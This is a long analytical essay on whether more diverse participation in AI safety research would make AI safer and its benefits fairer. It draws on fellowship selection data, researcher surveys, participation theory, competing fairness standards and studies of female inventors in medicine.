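# Diversity in AI safety research and the distribution of AI's benefits

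## What the claim says and what it depends on

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of it is technical. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the goals people intend. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn how it produces its outputs, and evaluators test what a system can do and how badly it can go wrong. Others work on governance, which covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that constrain how people build and use AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) sorts the technical work into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling those systems after release, and preparing society for the failures that still occur.

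AI safety research is a young field that developed largely outside universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from the news site Transformer, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Until recently, most academics considered the subject fringe. Non-profits, AI companies and online forums took on the work that departments and journals do in other sciences, and much of the money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement for using evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

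AI ethics research has different origins. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces it to studies of systems already in use, such as face-analysis software with unequal error rates across groups and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. The field has its own conferences, and its researchers tend to look for the source of a harm both in the model and in the setting where people build and use the system. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes AI ethics as focused on injustice and tangible harms and AI safety as focused on anticipating risks from growing capabilities, though researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems and weak governance. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) warns against treating the two as opposing camps, since many people hold views from both.

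People disagree about where AI safety ends and AI ethics begins. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest answer, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, including bias, surveillance and lost privacy. They observe that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice reserve the name for catastrophes that future systems might cause. Silva and Oduro see the narrower usage as a judgement about people, because it settles whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, argued against the broader usage in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. He said that a threat to civilisation and the mix of faces in generated pictures are plainly different problems, and that using one name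 for both only muddles them.

What "more diversity" means depends on how broadly AI safety research is defined. If the field includes only people working to prevent catastrophe, the complaint is that they are too alike. A broader definition already includes a second community from other disciplines, and the complaint is then that the two communities seldom work together.

### The claim in its strongest form

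People who call for wider participation usually claim that it will make AI safer and spread its gains to more people. In its strongest form, the argument is that people in a small group with similar training and similar lives will pick the problems that look urgent to them, overlook the same errors, and build their own idea of good behaviour into systems that everyone else has to live with. On this view, all of this improves if people who differ in the relevant ways join them and have real influence.

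Safety engineers describe a system as "acceptably safe" rather than simply safe, so somebody has to judge what is acceptable. In *Why safe AI needs diversity*, Ibrahim Habli, who directs a doctoral centre for safe AI at the University of York, therefore asks, "acceptable to whom, and under what circumstances?" Suppose a medical chatbot gives sound advice 99 times in 100, but nearly all the bad advice goes to patients writing in a second language. An assessor who looks only at the average may judge the chatbot acceptably safe, while a patient in that group would not, even with the same test results. Habli adds that outsiders have more reason to believe safety researchers who resemble the public they serve.

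The other main argument concerns correlated errors, meaning mistakes that members of a group tend to make together. Suppose ten researchers all came to the subject through the same book, which assumes that AI will leap from modest to overwhelming ability in a short time. If that assumption is wrong, all ten are wrong, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. People inside the field have made this argument about their own reading lists. *We are incredibly homogenous*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, argues more generally that sameness makes the community more efficient in the short term but harms its long-term ability to reason well.

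Shared background does save time, though. People who use the same concepts don't have to explain them to each other, and an organiser can hire a known colleague without weeks of vetting. Mature sciences don't reopen every settled question for each newcomer either, although the comparison is weaker for AI safety, which has so few settled questions. A broader field might also lose focus. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement built to address everybody's concerns would end up dropping the risk of human extinction, which Leicht thinks should be its central concern. Leicht is talking about political campaigning, but a research field with a fixed budget faces a similar choice.

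### Kinds of diversity and degrees of participation

"Diversity" covers several things, and a team can have one without the others. Demographic diversity is variety in gender, ethnicity, nationality, class and similar attributes. Habli's centre pursues it by hiding applicants' names, pronouns and previous institutions until the interview. Disciplinary diversity is variety in academic or professional training. When one of the centre's students wanted to study psychological harm from AI, the centre assembled a supervisory team of an AI academic, a mental health professor and a health scientist. Cognitive diversity is variety in the assumptions, information and methods that people bring to a problem. A researcher who expects AI to improve in a sudden jump and one who expects decades of gradual change add cognitive diversity to a team even if they share a nationality and a degree.

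The argument about correlated errors is an argument for cognitive diversity. A woman from Lagos and a man from Oslo who did the same doctorate under the same supervisor may share every assumption that matters to a given problem, or one of them may know something about how people use phones at home that the other would not guess. Demographic diversity helps catch errors only to the extent that it brings different assumptions or information, and that extent is an empirical question. Habli's argument about trust doesn't depend on this link. If the public puts more trust in a research community that looks like the public, demographic diversity matters directly for trust, whatever the researchers think.

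In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue for disciplinary variety. They say that a purely technical agenda cannot limit the dangers of advanced AI, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach can, meaning one that studies the system together with the people and institutions around it. This is a reason to include social scientists, but it does not by itself require that they come from anywhere in particular.

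How people take part matters as much as who they are. Membership means doing the research, as a Kenyan engineer does after joining an evaluation team. Consultation means giving input that someone else may use or ignore, as when a company surveys Kenyan users about what its chatbot should refuse to do. Authority means having power over the decision, as a panel of those users would if it could block the chatbot's release.

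The classic account of these differences comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the result, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation is on the fourth rung, among the forms Arnstein calls tokenism, because officials don't have to act on what they hear. Sometimes they do, as in Denver, where planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

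Membership can correspond to different rungs of the ladder. Arnstein points out that an agency can hire poor residents for their insight, to placate them, or to co-opt them, and that some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to silence them. A laboratory could likewise have a varied staff while the same few executives make every important decision. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) adapt the ladder to AI with four modes (consult, include, collaborate, own) and ask what is "on the table" in each project. For example, users have very little say if they can comment on the wording of a chatbot's warnings but not on whether to build the chatbot.

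### The steps between taking part and benefiting

Wider participation could make a difference in three ways. It could change which problems researchers choose. For example, someone whose relatives use a chatbot in Hausa may test its safeguards in Hausa. It could change which errors they catch, because a newcomer may question an assumption that everyone else takes for granted. And it could change which preferences developers build in, for instance when the people who rate a model's answers during training disagree about what counts as offensive. These effects are independent, so a varied team might choose new problems but be no better than the old one at spotting mistakes.

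After that, someone has to act on the research. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them. Finally, the changed systems have to alter who gains and who loses, which is the step that claims about fairness depend on.

Each step can hold while the next one fails, as in a case Arnstein describes from Providence, Rhode Island. Elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white met a city official to discuss where to put six playgrounds for young children. Several Black representatives pointed out that the plan put four in the white district and two in the Black one. Participation had worked as an error check, because the right people were in the room and saw the problem. The official answered with a long technical explanation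 about costs per square foot and available property, which most of the residents did not follow. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer division, but the residents endorsed the original plan.

What they lacked was authority, and perhaps a technical adviser of their own. Adding more residents to the meeting would have supplied neither.

### Robustness and equity

Claims that AI will be safer need different evidence from claims that it will be fairer. Robustness is how reliably a system or a field's conclusions hold up across people, languages and conditions. Equitable distribution means dividing AI's gains and harms between groups and countries according to a stated standard of fairness.

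If a tester finds that a chatbot's safeguards fail in Hausa and the developer repairs them, the system becomes more robust and Hausa speakers face less risk from it. But if most of them can't afford the useful version, nearly all the gains still go elsewhere. A government could also give every school in a poor region a free AI tutor that still has the faulty safeguards, which would spread access more fairly without making the tutor more robust.

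AI safety and fair distribution overlap, but more for harms than for benefits. When a system fails mainly for one group, fixing it makes the system more reliable and spreads harm more evenly. Even on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, AI safety is about reducing harm, and they exclude much work on power, legitimacy and human flourishing. The field could therefore achieve all its aims and still leave the benefits badly distributed.

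### What would count as a fair distribution

"Fair" can mean different things. One standard requires equal shares. Another gives priority to the worst off, so a gain counts for more the less its recipient has. A third requires only that everyone reach a sufficient minimum, regardless of inequality above it. In a hypothetical example, three groups of the same size start out equally well off, and AI could lead to any of three outcomes for them. The numbers are invented units of benefit, and the sufficient minimum is 10 units.

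| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Group C | Largest gap | Lowest share | Groups with at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | 8 | 9 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

X, Y and Z each rank best by one standard and worst by another. X is best and Y is worst if the standard is equal shares. Y is best and Z is worst if the standard is priority to the worst off, in the strict form based only on the lowest share. Z is best and X is worst if the standard is the number of groups that reach the minimum.

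The details of a standard also affect the ranking. A milder form of priority adds up the square roots of the shares, so each further unit counts for less. Y still comes first, with 12.2, but Z (8.7) now beats X (7.3). Someone who cares about a sufficient minimum might add up how far the groups fall short of 10, instead of counting the groups that reach it. The shortfalls are 12 for X, 3 for Y and 7 for Z, so Y again comes first.

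Researchers in the field differ in this way too. Bristow and colleagues read the alignment agenda as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the interests of the greatest number, including future generations. They read the ethics agenda as prioritarian or egalitarian, roughly the priority and equal-shares standards. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it had made the world fairer. Anyone who claims that diversity would spread AI's benefits more fairly should say which standard of fairness they are using.

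### Inclusion as something owed

Some defenders of inclusion argue that it is right regardless of its results. Delgado and colleagues distinguish an instrumental reason for participation from a normative one. The instrumental reason is that participation leads to better outcomes, though "better" may mean closer to what users need or merely more profitable for the designer. The normative reason is that including the people a technology may affect is the right thing to do. It has roots in theories of participatory democracy, which hold that people committed to an equal society should make decisions in an equal way. On this view, a company that set rules for millions of people without asking them would wrong them even if the rules were excellent.

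Experiments on team performance could neither support nor refute that argument. It also supports less than its defenders sometimes suggest. It is strongest as a reason to give people affected by a decision authority over it, or at least a real hearing. It is weaker as a reason to change who works in a laboratory, because a hundred new researchers from under-represented countries would have no mandate from anyone at home. The case for hiring them has to rest on fair access to the jobs or on what they would do for the research.

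## Who does AI safety research and how they are recruited

Fair access to jobs in AI safety research depends on who applies, whom employers choose, and who never hears of the jobs or can't afford to pursue them. The field has no professional register, and even its size is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, counts a few dozen people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. MATS, a fellowship that trains new researchers in Berkeley and London, puts the field's size at "a few thousand" in *We build the field of AI safety*. Researchers can find out who these people are only by surveying volunteers or counting applicants to particular programmes, and both methods miss people.

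### Gender

In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers. There were nearly nine men for every woman among the respondents, and most respondents were under 30. In a parallel survey of about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement many alignment researchers came from, there were roughly two men for every woman.

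AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents to its 2024 survey by posting on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. One reader objected that such a survey would attract junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The survey also found that 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. These figures mostly address the concern about seniority. The choice of forums is a bigger problem, because a computer science professor who studies how models fail but reads neither forum would probably never have heard of the survey.

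Each MATS cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, and 79% of the program's 700 or more alumni now work in AI safety and security. That is roughly 550 people in a field of a few thousand, so MATS's choice of fellows has a visible effect on who does the research.

The figures come from MATS (2026), an analysis of how the programme selected fellows over five cohorts. The analysis names no author, but MATS staff almost certainly wrote it. It uses the programme's application records and mentors' evaluations, recommends changes for the next cohort, and credits one data-processing step to "Sanyu". MATS's staff page describes Sanyu Rajakumar as the programme manager who runs applications.

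The table combines two parts of that analysis, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* and *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Cohort 10.0 ran in summer 2026. "Passed" means an applicant met the mentors' standard, which MATS could only approximate for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Applicants who gave their gender | Women among them | Men who passed | Women who passed |
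|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 878 | 517 | 126 (24%) | 8.2% (5.9–11.4) | 11.1% (6.7–17.8) |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 845 | 228 (27%) | 7.0% (5.2–9.4) | 5.3% (3.0–9.0) |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 700 | 205 (29%) | 9.3% (7.0–12.2) | 10.2% (6.8–15.2) |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 1,373 | 430 (31%) | 8.3% (6.7–10.2) | 7.0% (4.9–9.8) |

Women's share of applicants rose in every cohort. Their pass rate was higher than men's in two cohorts and lower in the other two, and the intervals overlap in all four. Over all four cohorts, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) passed. With samples this size, the true difference could still be about two percentage points in either direction, which is a fair amount when the pass rate is only 8%. Each cohort had 11 to 25 non-binary applicants, too few for a meaningful pass rate.

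Most of the imbalance at MATS arises before anyone reads an application. In cohort 10.0, 30 of the 107 people who passed were women, or 28%. If women had passed at the same rate as everybody else, their share would have been 31%. If half the applicants had been women and the pass rates had not changed, women would have made up about 46% of those who passed.

Similar pass rates don't prove that the judging was fair. Suppose women with middling qualifications assume the field is not for them and don't apply, while men with the same qualifications do. The women who apply will then be stronger on average and should pass more often, so equal rates would hide a bias against them. Equal rates could also hide a bias against men, if the men who apply are stronger on average. Cohort 10.0 offers a weak check, because MATS moved that year from separate reviews by each research group to a more central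 and partly blinded process. Women did no better relative to men than before, but much else about the process changed too. In every cohort, at least 38% of completed applications are missing from the gender figures.

The two sources' figures for women, 10% in 2024 and 31% in 2026, don't establish a rise because AE Studio surveyed people already doing technical research, while MATS counted applicants, including those for policy work, which attracts more women. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that women make up 22% of the AI workforce as a whole and 15% of its senior executives.

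### Ethnicity, country, discipline and politics

Ethnicity is harder to measure. MATS recorded applicants' race, but most groups were small and many answers were missing in cohort 9.0, so the results are too uncertain to show a pattern. The nearest figures describe technology companies in general. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite reports that fewer than 5% of employees at Microsoft, Google and Facebook were Black between 2018 and 2020. The ethnic mix of safety teams at such companies could differ.

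The best evidence on geography is the location of the institutions. Transformer describes the field as heavily concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where MATS also has its offices. These locations don't show where the researchers grew up, since MATS recruits internationally. A Kenyan engineer who moves to Berkeley still knows how people in Nairobi use their phones, but students in Nairobi can no longer visit that engineer for advice.

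Volunteer surveys are a poor way to estimate how many AI professionals work in each country. Abdulsalam and colleagues surveyed AI professionals of all kinds in 2023 and 2024 and received 796 complete responses. Of the respondents, 369 had employers in North America, 180 in Europe, 70 in Asia, 46 in Africa and 8 in South America. The team had advertised the survey at a conference in New Orleans and through groups for under-represented people in AI, so these figures are not evidence that North America has five times as many AI professionals as Asia.

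At MATS, 28% of applicants to cohort 9.0 had reached doctoral level, another 36% had a master's degree, and 2% had not been to college. The doctoral share had been 20% three cohorts earlier. The percentages for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%, so they don't show whether the trend continued. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, who studies the culture of AI safety, said that the people the field attracted had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, with some from philosophy.

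In AE Studio's 2024 survey, about 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves politically progressive to some extent. Only four of about 125 called themselves conservative, and many of the rest wrote in other labels. Political uniformity probably matters little for studying a model's internal computations, but it matters more for governance research. Governance proposals may need votes from conservative legislators, and a team with no conservatives has no member to point out which arguments won't persuade those legislators.

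The same survey gives a reason not to infer too much about people's beliefs from their backgrounds. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. AI has advanced so much since then that the forecasts are only of historical interest, but the mistake about colleagues still shows that the researchers disagreed with one another more than they realised. A newcomer who shared the majority's doubts might well have kept quiet about them.

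### How newcomers get in

Many people first come across AI safety by reading about it. Ahmed, then at Princeton University, and four colleagues began to study this route in 2022. They published the results in 2024 as *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography, or study based on close observation of a group. They started with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange before it went bankrupt. They then examined four kinds of activity: online community-building through forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions (Science & Justice Research Center, *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself*, 2025).

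They found that these activities support one another. A student reads the same few books as everyone else, among them Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and joins a forum where people discuss them. A careers adviser suggests working on AI. The student posts some research on the forum, where others quickly build on it without waiting for peer review, or enters a competition that pays for answers to a question the community already thinks important. Good posts build the student's reputation, which helps with getting the next grant or job, and after a few years the former student is writing posts for new students.

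Ahmed and colleagues call the result an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their observations: close networks, common jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with a large influence on policy. They saw a danger of monoculture, in which everyone reasons from the same assumptions. *Epistemic Norms* proposes a remedy that doesn't involve recruitment, which is to require researchers to publish their materials and document their tests. Outsiders could then challenge the results even if the community remained closed, but only if some of them had the time and expertise to do so.

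An ethnography can show how a route into the field works, but not how many people took it. Ahmed and colleagues started with the FTX Future Fund, so they were bound to meet many effective altruists. If they had started with researchers publishing at a machine-learning conference, they would have met more academics who came to safety through ordinary research on unreliable software. Ahmed is also an open critic who regards much of the concern about AI as hype. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's introduction argued that a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in print. Even so, people inside the field describe much the same networks, usually with more affection.

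Researchers have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Transformer reports that having a job in alignment is not enough. Some academics choose to stay away. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that the field used to arouse the same suspicion as someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

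Careers advice encourages interested readers to apply for work in AI safety. 80,000 Hours attributes much of the field's growth to fieldbuilding, insiders' term for the deliberate recruitment and training of new people. BlueDot Impact, a small team that runs introductory courses, has helped thousands of people learn about AI safety and look for work in it, according to *Building the field of AI safety*. 80,000 Hours tells would-be fieldbuilders that "dedication to the cause is critical", because committed people find it easier to inspire others. Recruiters chosen for their commitment may also find it easiest to inspire people who already share their views.

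Fellowships come next, and they have become hard to enter. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). About 2,200 people applied for cohort 10.0, and MATS made about 120 offers. It first used a language model to remove people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then used language models to score the remaining applications against written criteria. About 600 people advanced to the last stage, in which mentors' research groups ranked the applicants they wanted.

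One of MATS's selection criteria was agreement about risk. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that applicants ranked the risks from AI on the form and received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking matched a reference order. The aim was to find people who work on AI safety "for the right reasons". MATS has recommended keeping the score as a low-effort, effective screen, but warned against trusting it blindly. The score saves mentors from spending weeks with someone who has no interest in their subject, but applicants with good reasons for an unusual ranking also lose points. This filter could affect cognitive diversity more than the programme's small differences in pass rates between men and women do.

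Applicants who know people in the field are also more likely to succeed. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, research groups ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, against 7.2% of those who did not. An academic referee from the social sciences, the humanities or policy made a much smaller difference (10.3% against 8.4%), and applicants with a referee from an industry unrelated to AI did worse than those without one (4.4% against 9.2%). Some of these gaps reflect other differences between applicants, since someone who has worked at a safety organisation usually also knows the subject better. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the last stage, having a safety referee predicted ranking only slightly better than chance (0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

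Applying again seems to help too. About a quarter of the applicants to cohort 10.0 had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that research groups ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Perhaps they had learned more since they first applied, or only the strongest of the rejected candidates tried again. Either way, people who can afford a second year of preparation have an advantage over people who need a salary now.

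Personal knowledge of candidates matters even more in hiring. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise junior ones. An organisation that can't train its recruits looks for people who need little supervision, and it can tolerate few mistakes. It relies most on having worked with the candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague it already knows. Ordinary academic references have little influence, and one complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS turned away almost three-quarters of the people who offered to be mentors for its winter 2026 cohort. So the field has plenty of people willing to teach for a few months, and the shortage must be of people whom organisations trust to teach well and can employ for longer.

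Donors decide how many of these places exist. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have had limited interest in alignment research, which helps explain why the field relies so heavily on donors close to effective altruism. The largest donor it names, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving also funds Transformer and, along with Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supports MATS. People also move between these organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. Researchers whose ideas don't interest this circle have few other sources of funding.

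### What it costs to take part

MATS pays its fellows enough that a lack of savings need not keep anyone out. For autumn 2026 it offered $5,000 a month, a further $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The unpaid periods before and after the programme are harder for people without savings. Ahmed noted that a lot of voluntary work goes into the field, and a candidate may need months of it to build a record. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what obstacles to a career in AI safety remained, they mainly cited a lack of publications and funding.

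The programmes are also designed for people who can set aside their other commitments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a fellowship in 2025 and expected fellows to do six months of full-time research. People with other obligations could apply if they could still spend 40 hours a week on the project, which rules out a parent who looks after a child in the afternoons.

Visas narrow the choice further. Most fellows in MATS's summer 2026 cohort were to work in Berkeley, and the advertisement, *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, offered London as a fallback for anyone who could not get an American visa. MATS gives immigration support for its Berkeley office, but it said that fellows in an earlier cohort could not work there part time if they needed a J-1 visa, which the United States issues to exchange visitors. An American parent could therefore have asked to work half days in Berkeley,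 while a Nigerian parent who needed that visa would have had to do so remotely or from Britain.

Remote fellows miss the contacts that lead to jobs. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently hired for a small team, told Transformer that applicants he was already familiar with were much easier to deal with. People get to know each other by sharing an office or a house, and fellows who do this in the Bay Area after their fellowship ends have to pay Bay Area rents.

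*The Seeker's Game*, a collection of personal stories from the Bay Area, describes a young safety researcher who took care never to ask a stupid question because Berkeley seemed so elitist. This is one person's account, which they later endorsed less strongly. But it suggests one way a community could recruit newcomers and still learn nothing from them, since a question that sounds stupid sometimes exposes a bad assumption.

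In October 2026 Frances Lorenz and two colleagues published *Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026), a call for reports of sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination. They write that they have heard many first-hand accounts of mishandled complaints and of reporting systems that didn't work or didn't exist. They are collecting reports through confidential calls, and plan to ask major funders to require minimum standards from the organisations they support. The reports can't measure how common such incidents are, because people choose whether to respond and those with nothing to report aren't counted, but they could show how complaints go wrong. In a field where a senior colleague's recommendation is the best route to a job, someone harassed by that colleague has a strong reason to stay silent.

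The wider AI profession has related problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that people from under-represented groups and disabled employees reported worse experiences at work than their colleagues. The researchers recruited heavily through groups for women, Black, Latin American, queer and disabled people in AI, and expected people interested in the subject to be more likely to respond. The survey is therefore better evidence that these problems exist than of how widespread they are. It also did not single out safety researchers.

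### Attempts to recruit more widely

Several organisers in the field have tried to recruit people with different training. In the early 2020s, Refine, an incubator for new approaches to alignment, and PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, both looked for candidates from a broad range of backgrounds. Both ended up with less variety than their organisers wanted, which suggests that unwilling leaders are not the only reason the field lacks variety.

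One plausible explanation is that the candidates had already ruled themselves out. At the time, the main careers advice on technical safety described existing research, nearly all of which required mathematics or machine learning. A biology student could read that advice, accept that AI was the world's most important problem, and still conclude that biologists had nothing to offer. By the time an incubator went looking for biologists, few would have been thinking about AI safety.

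More than half of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey agreed that the field should be more multidisciplinary, although respondents had expected their colleagues to be lukewarm. Their free-text answers mentioned psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law and sociology. But hiring managers need people now who can quickly run experiments on a research programme that somebody else has designed, and sociologists rarely meet that need.

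Hiring priorities may change as AI takes over more of the routine work. In MATS's interviews, most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would place more value on people who can start new lines of research. For governance work, they already wanted people with experience of how government operates, which many technically strong candidates lack. Neither preference would necessarily bring in people from other disciplines, since a laboratory could look for new ideas and still prefer to get them from physicists.

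MATS also has some influence over the variety of research through its choice of mentors, who decide what the fellows work on. It aims to support a diverse range of research, and when 87 people applied to mentor one cohort, it asked a panel of anonymous advisers to rate them. However, a group of similar people can research varied topics, so this is at best a partial measure.

Another approach is to train people where they live. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers in AI safety and governance, and there are smaller hubs in cities such as Singapore and Buenos Aires. Local training means people don't need a visa or have to pay rent abroad. But it doesn't by itself give them a reference from someone an employer in Berkeley will recognise, so some graduates may be well trained but no more likely to be hired.

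The best test of any such programme is how many of its graduates are doing paid safety work a year or two later, compared with similar applicants who didn't get a place. Even MATS's figure of 79% has no such comparison group. Many of the applicants MATS narrowly rejected were probably good enough to find a job in the field anyway, and without knowing how many did, nobody can tell how much of the 79% is due to the fellowship.

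### The case for a small, selective community

Insiders who defend a tight community have practical reasons. One senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the supervision gets worse. If a team of six takes on someone who needs daily help, its most experienced member may lose months of research. A non-profit with a single grant might not be able to absorb that loss the way a large company could.

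Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. People who trust one another's judgement can act on a result the day they hear about it. If AI is likely to become dangerously powerful within a few years, a programme that starts with today's first-year undergraduates will finish too late to help.

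Organisations also have a reason to screen for motivation. Someone hired only for technical skill may later take that skill, and what they learned on the job, to a company racing to build more powerful systems. For an organisation that exists to reduce the danger from AI, that could be worse than leaving the post empty.

These are good reasons for caution in hiring but weaker reasons for keeping the present filters, because MATS's own data suggest that the filters are not very good at finding the best people. Information from the application forms explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. Some of that weakness is to be expected, because everybody admitted had done fairly well on the test and the remaining differences between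 them were small. Still, with predictions this weak, selectors can't be very confident that the person ranked 100th is better than the person ranked 150th.

The value of a trusted referee is also in doubt. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examined 86 fellows from cohort 9.0. Mentors gave fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the others. Among the 59 fellows who also had scores from a central review, adding referee type did not improve predictions of mentor ratings. The sample is small, and referee type is a much cruder measure than a frank conversation with someone who has worked with the candidate. Still, organisations that save time by rejecting applicants they have no connection to should want better evidence than this that they are rejecting the right people.

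If many applicants near the cut-off seem about equally good, mentors can choose among them for variety with little loss of quality. A mentor with two similarly promising candidates could take the one whose training or assumptions differ from the rest of the group. The mentor would still reject most applicants and require competence.

A laboratory that hires a known colleague can start work quickly. But if every laboratory does this, the risk of correlated errors grows across the field, and no single laboratory bears the full consequences. Funders are better placed to address this because they can see the whole set of grants.

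Insularity can waste time as well as save it. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle text, have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore the field's conferences and reinvent its methods. Spending a week explaining jargon to an academic from that field could save months of rediscovery. The argument from urgency also depends on a forecast, and a homogeneous community is badly placed to check it, even if the forecast turns out to be correct.

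A programme can be selective and still draw on a wide pool. MATS offered places to about 5.5% of its applicants in cohort 10.0. If twice as many people had applied and the newcomers had been just as able on average, the same 120 places could have gone to the top 2.7%. Selectors would capture only part of that gain because their judgements are noisy, and someone would have to read the extra applications. But MATS concluded from its own records that its applicant pool limits the quality of its fellows more than its scoring system does.

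## How scientists' backgrounds affect what gets studied

A wider pool of applicants could also change which problems AI safety researchers choose. The field is too young and too small to test this well, so the best evidence comes from older fields. In medicine especially, researchers can compare the topics of hundreds of thousands of patents and papers with the backgrounds of the people who produced them.

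### Women's patents and women's health

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, examined about 440,000 US biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010. They described their method in an earlier version of the study, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019). They inferred inventors' gender from first names, using only names associated with one gender at least 95% of the time. To identify whose health each patent concerned, they ran the first 2,500 characters of its title, abstract and summary through a program that the US National Library of Medicine uses to label medical research. Its labels include "Female", for work on female organs, diseases or biology, and "Male".

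All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health, according to *Patently underrepresented* (2021), a summary from IESE Business School, where Samila works. In the 2019 version, about 13% of all patents had the "Female" label, which suggests that this relative difference amounts to a gap of four or five percentage points. Koning wrote in The Conversation, a site where academics explain their work, that the difference was smaller for published research, at 12%.

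Patents with a female lead inventor are more likely to focus on women, partly because more women work in fields such as gynaecology. But when Koning and colleagues compared patents within 1,571 narrow disease categories, at least two-thirds of the association remained. One of those categories was atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder that affects both sexes. An inventor working on it can still study whether a drug has worse side effects in women, and female inventors were more likely to look for such differences.

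A correlation like this can't show that hiring a woman would have changed what a laboratory invented. A woman who already wanted to work on endometriosis may have looked for a company with an endometriosis project, and the company might have patented the same treatment if it had hired a man. Managers may assign women to projects on women's health. Or growing demand for such products may have attracted both investment and female scientists.

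Koning and colleagues tried to test the last possibility. They used patents for surgery and instruments to measure demand, because the share of women leading those inventions had hardly changed since the late 1970s. If demand were the cause, accounting for it should have weakened the link between female inventors and drugs for women, but the link stayed almost the same. They still did not claim direct causation, because their data included no event that suddenly raised the number of female inventors for unrelated reasons.

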